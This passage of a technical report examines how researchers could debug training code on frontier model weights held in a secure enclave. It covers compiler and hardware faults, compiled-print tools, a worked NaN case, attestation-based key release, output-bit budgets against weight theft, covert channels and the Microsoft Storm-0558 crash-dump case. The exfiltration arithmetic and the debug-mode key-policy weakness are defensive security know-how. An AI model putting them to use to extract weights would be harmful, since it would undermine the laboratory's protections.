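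A workaround for an earlier precision problem had hidden this bug. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could get different results for which token was most likely. For example, one part might record the highest probability as 0.4006. If another part then searched a BF16 copy for tokens with at least that probability, it would find none, because the copy stores the same number as 0.4004. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for tokens that went missing when Claude was set to always choose the most likely one. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed the fault in the approximate method.

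The third bug was hard to pin down because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis because they kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

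A researcher using the workflow, by contrast, would know exactly which prompts failed, since they were hers, but would have no access to the system that failed. Anthropic's engineers presumably had that access, and it still took them more than a week to start undoing the change behind the compiler fault. They also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though they had not reproduced the fault on that model. They eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and did more of the calculation in 32 bits.

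Better tests might have caught some of this earlier. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, which it would run continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Chips that wait for each other

A job can also stop without any error. A single long text can trigger the hangs Yang described, which arise when each chip compiles for itself. Suppose 15 chips receive texts of a length they have already compiled for, and the sixteenth receives a longer one that needs a new compilation. The 15 reach the next collective and wait for the sixteenth. If it takes too long, or its new program performs different collectives, the job never continues.

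According to Yang, people either stop the compiler from basing decisions on anything that differs between chips or add collectives so that every chip uses the same decisions. Compiling once and sending the same program to every chip avoids the problem. PyTorch 2.14 has an option to do this, which would suit an enclave well.

Hangs have other causes too. Wen and colleagues' first run of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on several machines never finished its first step. Every GPU appeared busy and the log stayed empty, but one GPU was stuck in a collective. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that a hung job usually logs nothing until it times out after 30 or 60 minutes. They tracked 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months, and hangs made up about 10 percent of the incidents.

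### Faulty hardware

Large training runs are interrupted often. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) attributes 78 percent of the interruptions in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs to hardware and 7 percent to software bugs. It estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and, with ordinary recovery taking about 10 minutes, would be training only 44 percent of the time. The system it describes raises this to 80 percent by restarting only the affected group of machines while the others continue.

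Most hardware failures are obvious, and software can replace the machine automatically. The exception is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM (2026)* cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini's training. In the later Meta job, NaNs and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines, but finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Engineers worked out which machine held those weights and tested it. Doing the same in an enclave would require permission to look at individual weights.

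NaNs accounted for only 148 of some 55,000 incidents at ByteDance, but they took an average of 71 minutes to resolve, compared with about a minute and a half for ordinary GPU errors. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool missed about 30 percent of silent corruption.

When other checks don't find the faulty machine, ByteDance runs a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered from 0, and number 13 is faulty. Engineers split them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. They then regroup the machines by the remainder after dividing each machine's number by six. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, so the engineers can identify machine 13 as the only one in both failing groups.

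These figures mostly describe training jobs that last weeks or months. At either failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues give, an hour-long experiment on 64 servers with eight GPUs each would fail less than once in 50 runs. A researcher whose short experiment crashes should therefore suspect her code or the software before the hardware.

### Who can fix what

The error message alone often doesn't show who has to act. Wan and colleagues classified the causes of a month of incidents at ByteDance in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs. Users' code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, but only 5 of 26 hangs. The share for memory errors would probably be lower under the workflow, because a researcher submitting a graph could use only approved GPU routines, while users' code at ByteDance included hand-written ones. She could still cause a memory error by giving an approved routine a tensor too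 large for it.

| Fault | What the researcher can change | What the operators can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor too big for 32-bit indexing | Split the tensor | Switch to a routine with 64-bit positions |
| Overflow or lost updates | Do the sensitive steps in 32 bits | Change the format of stored weights |
| Wrong compiled result | Avoid the operation that triggers it | Repair the compiler or return to an older version |
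| Chips compile different programs | Use inputs of fixed size | Compile once for all chips |
| Fragmented memory | Use smaller or fixed-size tensors | Change how PyTorch reserves memory |
| Faulty chip | Nothing | Remove the machine and run the graph again |

The operators can rule out many causes without showing the researcher anything. At ByteDance, each machine can run one training step of a reference model with known weights and a fixed input, and any machine whose answer differs by even one bit is suspect. This test uses neither research code nor protected weights. The operators can also run the graph again, which needs no new approval because the signed file has not changed. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting resolved 23 percent of failures. Going back to an earlier version of the users' code resolved another 9 percent, and the engineers could then look for the mistake while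 training continued.

A new research graph that triggers an old compiler bug is harder to deal with, because the operators may not know the correct output. The researcher could send a known-answer test with her graph, consisting of a small set of random weights, an input, and the output her eager code produced from them. The operators would run the test on the enclave's compiler and chips before loading the protected weights, and any difference larger than rounding error would point to the software or the hardware. The test would still miss a fault that, like Anthropic's, appears only at certain batch sizes, unless it happened to use one of them.

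## How can researchers debug a run they cannot step through?

A known-answer test can point to a fault in the enclave's compiler or chips, but it won't reveal a mistake in the research code. A researcher would normally look for that kind of mistake in an interactive session, where she can set a breakpoint to pause the program at a chosen line and inspect any suspicious value. She can also add a print statement or change a line and run the code again, often within a minute. On the protected model, she has to decide what to inspect before the run starts, and she has to go through the gate again to test each new idea.

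Tests of an automated debugger give a rough idea of how much quick feedback helps. *Ekka* (2026) diagnoses silent errors in running language models by matching up activations component by component. The matching was 54.9 percent more accurate when the tool could check and correct its own matching code instead of writing it in one attempt. However, prepared tools mattered more for the diagnosis itself. The first diagnosis was right 69 percent of the time without the correction loop, but only 39 percent of the time without the helper tools and knowledge base. This is mildly encouraging for researchers who can prepare as much as they like but get few attempts.

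### Printing from inside a compiled program

An ordinary print statement causes a graph break, so code that contains one may not export. Researchers can instead use a special print operator, which the compiler records in the graph like any other operation. PyTorch's *Introducing debug-graph-breaks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 typically suggested excluding the print from compilation, a worse fix because it leaves the print outside the graph.

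In May 2026 the PyTorch team expanded this operator into a set of tools, described in *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile*. The operator now works on tensors split across chips. Each chip prints its own slice, and the researcher can limit printing to certain chips. Another tool prints the size of gradients during the backward pass, and a published recipe automatically adds prints to every layer of a model. None of these tools causes a graph break. The post's examples use a compiler setting that captures the graph but doesn't generate optimised chip code, so they don't show how the tools affect a fault in fully compiled code.

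JAX has similar tools, plus a breakpoint for compiled programs, which PyTorch's set lacks. According to JAX's *Compiled prints and breakpoints*, the program pauses at the breakpoint and the researcher can inspect values and then resume, but she can't step to the next line.

| Purpose | PyTorch | JAX | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a value | Print operator | `jax.debug.print` | Text output of the process running the program |
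| Run custom logging code | `leaf_function` | `jax.debug.callback` | A Python function the researcher wrote |
| Pause and look around | None in this set | `jax.debug.breakpoint` | An interactive prompt |
| Report a failed check | None in this set | `checkify` | A value returned with the result |

The methods in the first three rows require a host process, an ordinary program running beside the chips that can receive the values. JAX copies each printed value from the chip to the host and passes it to a Python function. A breakpoint may copy every intermediate value in the program. PyTorch's `leaf_function` wraps any Python function so that the compiler doesn't analyze its code, and the function can write files or run any computation.

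In an enclave, the host process belongs to the laboratory and contains none of the researcher's Python, so a callback would have nothing to call. JAX probably would not export a graph with a debug callback anyway, because by default it allows only the custom routines on its list of stable ones. The operators could install an approved program that passes text from a print operator to the gate. Printed values would then need the same checks as any other output.

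Printing a tensor in a sharded JAX program makes all the chips synchronise and gathers the values on one of them, so it is safer to print the tensor's norm. Prints can also arrive out of order, and the option that preserves their order raises an error in some kinds of parallel code.

### Returning the diagnosis as an output

The researcher can avoid the host process by making each debug value an ordinary output of the graph. Because the graph is a list of operations, a script can insert a new operation after any existing one and return its result, without changing her source code. For each layer, the script might return the largest and average absolute values and the number of invalid elements.

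For a model with 80 layers, these three statistics come to 240 numbers per step, or 240,000 over a run of 1,000 steps. Most of them would be useless, so the enclave could keep only the statistics from the last ten steps in memory and send out those 2,400 numbers if a step fails. Even these numbers may reveal something about the weights.

Such statistics can show that values are exploding, that a layer outputs only zeros, or that an update has left the weights unchanged. They are less useful for catching mistakes that produce wrong values of normal size, such as averaging over the wrong dimension.

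JAX's *Introduction to debugging* describes a more precise check, `checkify`, which adds tests for invalid numbers and out-of-range positions to a function. In one example, the function takes the sine of infinity, and the tool reports that the sine operation produced a NaN and gives the line of code. `checkify` returns the error alongside the function's normal result, which suits an enclave better than a callback. The graph could also return only a code number, and the researcher could look up the message in a table on her side.

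JAX also has a setting that stops a program with a Python error as soon as a NaN appears. The setting doesn't work in code compiled with `pjit` or `pmap`, the JAX functions for spreading a program over many devices, so it is of little use for a frontier model.

The researcher can also use the returned numbers to try to reproduce the fault outside the enclave. If a layer's activations reached 40,000 just before the failure, she can feed random numbers of that size into the same code on a proxy, where she can stop at any point with a debugger. JAX can also show her how a compiled program has split an array across chips. If the proxy fails in the same way, she can test fixes without using the enclave. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something missing from the proxy run, such as the pattern of the real activations or a fault in the enclave's software. Researchers are likely to request live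 access for faults they can't reproduce on a proxy.

### Isolating crashes, hangs and compiler faults

Extra outputs don't help when a run crashes, because a crashed run may return nothing. The researcher can cut the graph in two and submit the first half. If it finishes, the crash is probably in the second half. For a graph of 4,000 operations, finding the faulty one by repeated halving takes 12 submissions. The search would be much faster if the enclave ran the graph in 100 pieces, waited for each to finish, and reported the number of the last one that did. One submission would then narrow the search to 40 operations, and the intermediate tensors would never leave the enclave. However, the compiler can't merge operations across a cut, so cutting the graph may make the fault disappear, as adding a print can.

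To debug a job that hangs, engineers need a record that began before the hang. PyTorch's Flight Recorder keeps a list of each chip's recent collectives. Engineers can compare the lists to see which chip failed to join the collective that the others are waiting for. The recorder used to work only with NVIDIA's communication library, but PyTorch extended it to all such libraries in version 2.14. Operators could leave it on for every job and tell the researcher only which operation stalled.

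If the compiler may be at fault, operators can switch off one part of it at a time. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, has separate switches for CUDA graphs, for PyTorch's code generator and for compilation as a whole. If NaNs disappear when only the code generator is off, the routines it generates are the likely cause. The captured graph still runs in this mode, so an enclave with a similar switch could come close to the eager comparison without running any research Python inside it. Operators would also need to test with an empty compiler cache, since the vLLM project warns that its cache is not always correct.

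The next step in vLLM's debugging guide is to edit the generated code and add breakpoints or prints, which requires direct access to the machine. The guide also recommends a tool that shows every stage of compilation, including any condition the compiler has placed on the batch size. The researcher can use that tool outside the enclave if she has the same compiler.

### Why a debugging session cannot get the key

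Confidential computing blocks breakpoints, so vendors provide a debug mode for engineers working on the software that runs inside the protected area. The risk is that someone starts the real software in that mode, loads the real weights and reads them.

Laboratories can prevent this through the way they release the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design, in which the weights stay encrypted everywhere outside the protected area:

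1. The protected program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. It requests a signed attestation document, which contains the public key and measurements of the program. A measurement is a hash, a long number computed from the code that changes if the code changes.
3. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its policy.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program holding the private key can open it.

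Amazon's version is called Nitro Enclaves. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, the measurements cover the whole software image, the operating system kernel, the application, the certificate that signed the image, and the identity and permissions of the machine that started it. In debug mode, all of these measurements are zeros, so they don't match the policy and the key service doesn't release the key. An engineer can still debug the same program, but only with dummy weights.

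The protection depends on the key policy rejecting all-zero measurements. Every debug-mode enclave has these measurements, whatever code it runs, so a policy perhaps left over from testing that accepted them would give any such enclave access to the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside the protected area too. Prowler, a cloud security tool, searches the past 90 days of logs for debug-mode enclaves that called a key, and rates any it finds as high severity.

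An attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account could also change the policy by adding themselves to the list of those allowed to decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the protected area. They also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a program needs the weights. When engineers retire a protected program because of a security flaw, they have to remove its access, or an attacker could start the old version and exploit the flaw.

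If each research graph were part of the measured software, every submission would change the measurements, and someone would have to update the key policy. A laboratory could instead measure a fixed program that loads graphs and checks their signatures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly recommend a generic model loader, which can serve many models and rarely needs to change.

Graphics chips need their own protection because the weights are unencrypted while the chip computes with them. NVIDIA's H100 has three modes. In the first, confidential computing is off and the chip runs normally. The second turns confidential computing on, uses firewalls to block outside access, and disables the performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the chip is doing. The third, CC-DevTools, follows the same steps as the protected mode but disables the security protections and turns the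 counters back on, so engineers can find out why a program is slow.

Nobody can switch a failed run into developer mode to see what went wrong, because changing modes requires a chip reset, after which the firmware wipes the chip's memory. The attestation report also shows when developer mode is on, so a key service can refuse to release the key to the weights. Engineers could use developer mode to investigate slow routines on a copy of the enclave with random weights. On newer Blackwell servers, NVIDIA extends the protected mode across up to eight chips and encrypts the links between them.

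### Apple's service without a shell

Apple already runs a large AI service that its own engineers can't log into. Private Cloud Compute handles requests from Apple devices that need a larger model than the device can run. It protects users' data rather than model weights, but its operators face much the same problem of fixing machines whose contents they must not see.

During an outage, engineers at most cloud companies can open a remote shell, a live command line on the machine. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that it is very hard to limit what someone does with such access. For example, an administrator backing up a failing server might accidentally copy users' data. Apple therefore left out remote shells and interactive debugging, even for severe incidents.

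The machines also have no general logging system. Only logs and measurements that engineers have specified in advance, in a fixed format, may leave, and several layers of review check them for user data. SecurityWeek reports that Apple published the source code of splunkloggingd, the component that filters the logs. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the Virtual Research Environment, a replica that Apple gives outside security researchers to examine. It runs nearly the same software on a Mac, and researchers use it much as they would a proxy.

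In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the ban on privileged access still applies, although the full protections were to be phased in over the summer. Apple also planned to let security researchers use live machines in a special research mode.

Private Cloud Compute is good evidence that a company can operate a stable service with predefined logs, but weaker evidence about research. Apple's original machines can't compile or load new code while running, so all the software on them comes from a signed release that engineers can test beforehand. A research enclave would receive new and possibly faulty graphs every day. Apple also doesn't appear to have published how long its engineers take to diagnose a fault, or how often they need a log nobody specified.

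### An invalid loss at step 400

Suppose a researcher is fine-tuning a protected mixture-of-experts model with 80 layers. She wants each router to choose its experts more decisively, so she adds a penalty on entropy, a measure of how evenly the router spreads its probability among them:

```
p = softmax(scores)              # one probability per expert
entropy = -(p * log(p)).sum()
```

A researcher's code runs for 1,000 steps on a small proxy model without trouble. On the protected model, the loss falls normally through step 399, then becomes NaN at step 400 and stays NaN. She runs the text from step 400 through the proxy and gets a normal loss, so the text alone is not the cause.

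Her first submission checks when the fault began. The update at step 399 could have damaged the weights even though that step's loss looked fine. She therefore asks for four numbers per step, and the enclave restarts from a copy of the weights that it saved after step 300:

```
step   invalid weights at start   task loss   entropy   gradient norm
399               0                 1.84       0.31         0.72
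400               0                 1.83       NaN          NaN
```

The weights were still valid when step 400 began, and the ordinary part of the loss was normal, so the fault must be in the new entropy term.

That term uses four operations in each layer (softmax, logarithm, multiplication and sum), which makes 320 places to look. Her second submission tests all of them in the order they run and returns the position of the first failure:

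```
ok = stack([isfinite(t).all() for t in tensors]).int()   # 320 ones or zeros
first_bad = argmin(ok)       # position of the first zero
all_ok = ok.min()            # needed because argmin is also 0 if all pass
```

She also asks for the largest gap between the highest and lowest router scores in each layer, so the submission returns 82 numbers. The first failure is at position 241. Counting from zero, 241 is 60 × 4 + 1, the logarithm in layer 60. The test rejects infinities as well as NaNs. A test for NaNs alone would have flagged the multiplication, one operation too late.

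The score gap in layer 60 is 105. No other layer has a gap above 70, and the gap on the proxy never passed 30. With a gap of 105, softmax gives the lowest-scoring expert a probability of at most e^−105, or about 2.5 × 10^−46. The smallest positive number a 32-bit float can hold is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the probability becomes exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and zero times minus infinity is NaN.

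She can now reproduce the fault on her own machine by setting two router scores to 105 and 0. Her first repair replaces the product with zero wherever the probability is zero:

```
where(p > 0, p * log(p), 0)
```

The loss is now normal, but the debugger shows that the gradient is still NaN. The gradient calculation also goes through the discarded product, where it multiplies zero by infinity. If she had submitted this version, step 400 would have looked fine and step 401 would have failed.

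Her second repair uses `log_softmax`, which computes the logarithms directly from the scores. It gives −105 instead of minus infinity, so the product is zero and the gradient is finite. Her third submission uses this version and restarts from the weights saved after step 300. The losses up to step 399 match the original run apart from rounding, and training continues to step 1,000.

With a live session, she could have paused at step 400, seen the zero and tried both repairs in one sitting. Even without one, she could have avoided the first two submissions by including the 82 diagnostic numbers in the original graph and having the enclave return them for the first step that failed. A laboratory could add the validity checks to every graph automatically, but only someone who understood the experiment would have thought to ask for the gap between router scores.

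## How much could debug outputs reveal about the weights?

The 82 numbers that led the researcher to the faulty logarithm take up 328 bytes, at four bytes each. The researcher could see from them that one layer's router had become unusually decisive, but nobody could rebuild a model from them. The gate still can't treat every set of 82 numbers as harmless, because whoever writes a graph chooses what it computes and returns, and can label any value "score gap". An attacker who took over the researcher's account could use the same 328 bytes to return some of the weights.

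Allowing only single numbers instead of whole tensors limits the size of debug outputs but not what they can encode. A 32-bit number can carry up to 32 bits of information about anything the graph can access, including the weights. A checker may or may not notice that a graph computes something odd, so the only firm limit is the total number of bits that leave. A million bits of output can reveal at most a million bits about the weights, whatever the graph computes.

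### A budget for a trillion weights

As a hypothetical example, suppose the protected model has a trillion one-byte weights, or 1 terabyte, and the laboratory runs 2,000 research jobs a day. If each job returns 10 MB, the outputs total 20 GB a day and match the size of the model after 50 days. At 10 KB per job, that would take about 137 years.

Researchers can produce megabytes of debug output without meaning to. Ten statistics on each of 100 layers, recorded for 1,000 steps, come to a million numbers, or 4 MB. The table applies the same calculation to this log and to some outputs from earlier examples.

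| What each job returns | Size | Time for 2,000 jobs a day to reach 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| The 82 numbers from the router example | 328 bytes | About 4,200 years |
| Three statistics for each of 80 layers, last ten steps only | 9.6 KB | About 143 years |
| One activation vector, 16,384 numbers wide | 33 KB | About 42 years |
| Ten statistics for each of 100 layers, all 1,000 steps | 4 MB | 125 days |
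| One layer's activations for 8 long prompts | About 1 GB | Half a day |

A limit of 10 KB per job would allow the first two but rule out returning even one activation vector, which a researcher might want to compare with a vector from another run. She could have the enclave compare them and return a single similarity score, but she would have to choose the comparison beforehand.

These times assume that an attacker controls every job and uses every bit, so they greatly overstate the danger from one dishonest researcher. Someone who submits ten of the 2,000 daily jobs would need 200 times as long. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that compression reduces the amount of data a thief needs to extract, so a laboratory should leave a wide margin.

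The 10 KB limit roughly agrees with RAND's example of a cap below 1 percent of the weights per year. For this model, 1 percent is 10 GB, or 13.7 KB for each of the 730,000 jobs in a year.

A slow leak also gives the laboratory more time to notice. If monitoring had a 1 percent chance of detecting a theft on any given day, it would miss a 50-day theft about 60 percent of the time, but a year-long theft less than 3 percent of the time. A thief who needs decades will also end up with an obsolete model.

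The count has to include everything the researcher can observe, such as error messages and whether the job finished. Security specialists call an unintended route for information a covert channel. Gligor (1993), in a guide for the US National Computer Security Center, covered how to identify these channels and estimate how much they can carry. The laboratory can limit most of this extra information by replacing free-text error messages with codes. If there are 256 possible errors, each report needs only one byte.

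### The hardware cap in the SL5 draft

An attacker who controls the software can bypass any budget it enforces. Thiergart and colleagues' draft therefore uses hardware to cap outbound data. Equipment at the edge of a Weight Enclave physically prevents data from leaving faster than a fixed rate. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted physical media.

The draft gives no specific rate. Laboratories are to base the limit on the model's size and the attackers they expect, and the appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question. RAND's 1 percent would be about 2,500 bits per second for the invented model, roughly the speed of a home modem in the late 1980s.

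The draft assumes that models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave, and it requires other controls if they are not. Debug outputs could easily meet this assumption, since 2,000 jobs a day at 10 KB each produce only 7.3 GB a year. The model's own text is less likely to meet it. If the model writes a billion tokens a day for staff and research agents outside the enclave, at about four bytes per token, that would be 4 GB a day, or 1 TB in 250 days.

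Those 4 GB are also 200 times the daily debug output. A single cap high enough for the text would hardly restrict the research jobs, so a separate and much lower limit for those jobs would make more sense. The draft doesn't discuss separate limits, but it calls for bandwidth accounting, which could record how much each kind of job sends.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data. A laboratory can remove the model's private reasoning from its answers, combine results before they cross the boundary, extract only the necessary information, or move a system that needs a lot of data into the enclave. The same ideas work for debugging. In the router example, the graph ran 320 checks but returned only the position of the first failure. For any job, approved software could similarly keep the full 4 MB log in the enclave and return short answers to a few questions about it.

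The draft warns about composition attacks, in which harmless operations leak data in combination. A series of graphs could do the same even if each one passed the gate. A reviewer who looks at one graph at a time would miss this, and so would a check on the order of operations within each graph. A running total would at least limit what the whole series could reveal, without anyone having to work out how the graphs fit together.

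Anthropic already has a looser form of outbound limit. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. If unusual traffic suggests a theft, security systems can block it. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. To set up the controls, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and any laboratory that wants a debug budget would have to do the same first.

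Outsiders can't tell how much tighter Anthropic's limits have become since then. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still lists these limits among ten controls that protect its weights, but it redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Its protections still don't cover sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That probably includes many of the researchers whose sessions the workflow would replace.

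### The crash dump that nobody found

Limiting the number of bits in an output does little to protect a cryptographic key. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so a 10 KB output can hold more than 300 of them. A leak can also happen without anyone writing a malicious graph. When a program fails, the system may save a crash dump, which is a copy of the program's memory, and engineers may then move it somewhere more convenient to study.

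The best-known example of this danger is Microsoft's explanation for a theft in 2023, though the evidence for it turned out to be much weaker than the company first suggested. In May and June of that year, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, links the group to China. The intruders used a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

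Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how the group probably obtained the key. According to this account, the signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump. Microsoft's software normally removes secrets from dumps, but a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, left the key in this one, and another check failed to detect it. Engineers then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, where a credential scan also missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this the most probable route.

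In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft had also described moving the dump as consistent with its standard debugging process, but now explained that the rules at the time hadn't prohibited it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was harsher. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that the account was inaccurate, but it corrected the account four months later, and only after the board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft's investigators had worked through 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group obtained the key.

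So Storm-0558 isn't a proven case of a key leaking through a crash dump. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment and that the group reached it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineering account. This is worth taking seriously because Microsoft is describing its own systems, but it is unproven. Microsoft also says in the correction that its continuing investigation had found limitations in the tools that scan for credentials, so a laboratory shouldn't count on such tools to clean up its debug outputs.

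The firmer lesson is to keep logs, because their absence is a large part of why the question remains open. A laboratory with a small debug budget could keep every output indefinitely at almost no cost, and search them all if it later suspected someone. At 10 KB per job, 2,000 daily jobs return 7.3 GB in a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Microsoft now prohibits taking such dumps out of production. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, which can sign data without revealing the key. A laboratory can protect its keys this way but not its weights, because the chips need the weights in memory to run the model. A full dump from one GPU with 80 GB of memory could contain 8 percent of the invented model.

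Raw dumps should therefore stay inside the enclave. An approved program could extract the error code, the number of the operation that failed and the sizes of its inputs, which together take less than 100 bytes. That is enough to diagnose a tensor that was too large or an operation the chip doesn't support, but probably not memory corruption, which an earlier operation may have caused. In that case, somebody with permission to read the dump would have to investigate for the researcher.

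### What each defence costs in debugging

Rounding is probably the defence that hinders researchers least. If the enclave's software reduces each 32-bit statistic to 8 bits, the 4 MB log shrinks to 1 MB, and the researcher can still see whether a value is close to 1 or close to a million. But rounding can hide the cause of a fault that depends on an exact threshold. In the router example, rounding to one significant digit would have turned the gap of 105 into 100. A 32-bit number can just barely represent the probability for a gap of 100, so the researcher might have ruled out the real cause. Rounding also prevents researchers from comparing two versions of a program whose results differ only in the last few digits. Making the exact comparison inside the enclave and returning a yes or no solves both problems.

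Per-person budgets limit how many outputs each researcher can have without changing the outputs themselves. If 200 researchers share the 2,000 daily jobs equally and each job returns 10 KB, each researcher needs about 3 MB a month. At that limit, a thief with one stolen account would get 36 MB a year and need nearly 28,000 years to collect a terabyte. Per-person budgets are the best protection against a single bad insider or a stolen password.

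The budget is hardest on researchers with difficult bugs. Most people will use far less than 3 MB a month, but someone chasing an intermittent fault may want the full 4 MB log, which is more than the whole month's budget. The laboratory could let colleagues lend that researcher part of their budgets, though an attacker could ask for the same thing. A researcher may also run hundreds of AI agents. If each agent had its own budget, starting more agents would create more budget, so the budget has to belong to a person or a project.

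A fixed output format can be weak or strong. A weak format specifies only the layout, such as three numbers per layer. This makes the outputs easy to count, but whoever writes the graph still decides what the numbers mean. With a strong format, the laboratory's own code computes a standard set of statistics at standard places in the model, and the researcher can't add any. An attacker then has much less choice, but can still write a graph that changes what happens in the model before that code measures it.

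The strong form also limits debugging the most. Standard statistics would show that the loss had become NaN and perhaps which layer was responsible. But bugs in research code are usually in the new part, which the standard statistics don't cover. They probably wouldn't include the gap between router scores, for example. A laboratory could allow new statistics after a separate review, but the researcher would have to wait for that review while trying to find a bug.

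Human review suits text better than numbers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which publishes security rules for Australian government systems, calls for extra checks, such as validating digital signatures and searching text for keywords, when people manually export data from secret systems. Data that fails a check goes into quarantine until someone reviews it. A keyword search finds nothing in a list of 2,500 statistics, and a person reading the list probably won't do much better. Reviewers are more useful earlier, when they can read the graph and ask why an experiment on refusals needs a particular number from layer 12. Health and statistical agencies also rely on people to check researchers' outputs, but those outputs are mostly tables that a trained person can interpret.

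Reviewing everything would also take a lot of staff. At five minutes per job, 2,000 jobs a day would need about 21 full-time reviewers, who would see almost nothing but harmless numbers. Thiergart and colleagues require human review only for incoming data that automated detectors have flagged, and they let the organisation review a sample if there is too much. A laboratory could treat outgoing data the same way. Review would then hinder debugging mainly when outputs are unusual, but unfortunately unusual bugs require such outputs.

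Delayed release gives the laboratory time to detect misuse but does not reduce the number of bits released. If the enclave holds every output for 24 hours, the laboratory can compare it with others from the same account, and if it discovers a stolen password within a day, it can cancel everything still waiting. This is the most disruptive of the five defences for debugging, because each attempt depends on the result of the last. The router bug took three submissions, so a day's delay on each would have turned an afternoon's work into at least three days. A search that halves the graph 12 times would take 12 days. Researchers would respond by asking for as much as possible in every submission, which would make it harder to stay within a small output budget.

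Delaying only the large outputs would make more sense. Suppose the enclave releases anything up to 1 KB immediately, counting all of it towards the researcher's budget, and 1,900 of the 2,000 daily jobs stay below that size. The other 100 may return up to 100 KB each, after a person has reviewed the request. At five minutes each, those reviews take one person a little over eight hours a day. The outputs from all 2,000 jobs add up to about 4.3 GB a year, or 0.43 percent of the model. The router bug would have needed one reviewed request, because the four numbers per step for steps 301 to 400 take up 1.6 KB. The researcher could have avoided that review by asking for only the last 50 steps.

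## What happened where people already write code against a stand-in?

Researchers may dislike a laboratory's output budgets and review times enough to demand the old arrangement back. Four existing systems give some idea of how likely that is. In all of them, people develop code in one place and send it to run in another, where they can't freely look around. Two run AI models, and the other two hold confidential records about people. None protects frontier weights, so each is only a partial test of the workflow.

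### Experiments on shared open models

The closest match is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs other people's experiments on large open models. Researchers write the experiments with a software library called NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduced both, and the US National Science Foundation supports them.

In the 2024 design, a researcher downloads only the model's skeleton, which has every layer at its true size but no weights. She writes PyTorch code inside a marked block. The library records the block's operations as an "intervention graph" instead of running them, and she can use fake tensors to check shapes and data types during recording. The library then saves the graph as text and sends it to NDIF. If the model is split across many chips, every piece receives the whole graph. NDIF runs the graph together with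 the model and returns only the values she marked for saving.

The graph can read values from the model, such as the output of layer 20, and write changed values back, but it must not contain a loop. A researcher can use the output of layer 20 to change layer 30, but can't use the output of layer 30 to change layer 20, because layer 30's output already depends on layer 20's. Software can reject a graph with a loop even without the weights.

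The skeleton, like the fake copy used for export, can expose shape errors but can't compute values, so the researcher still has to try her method on a small model first.

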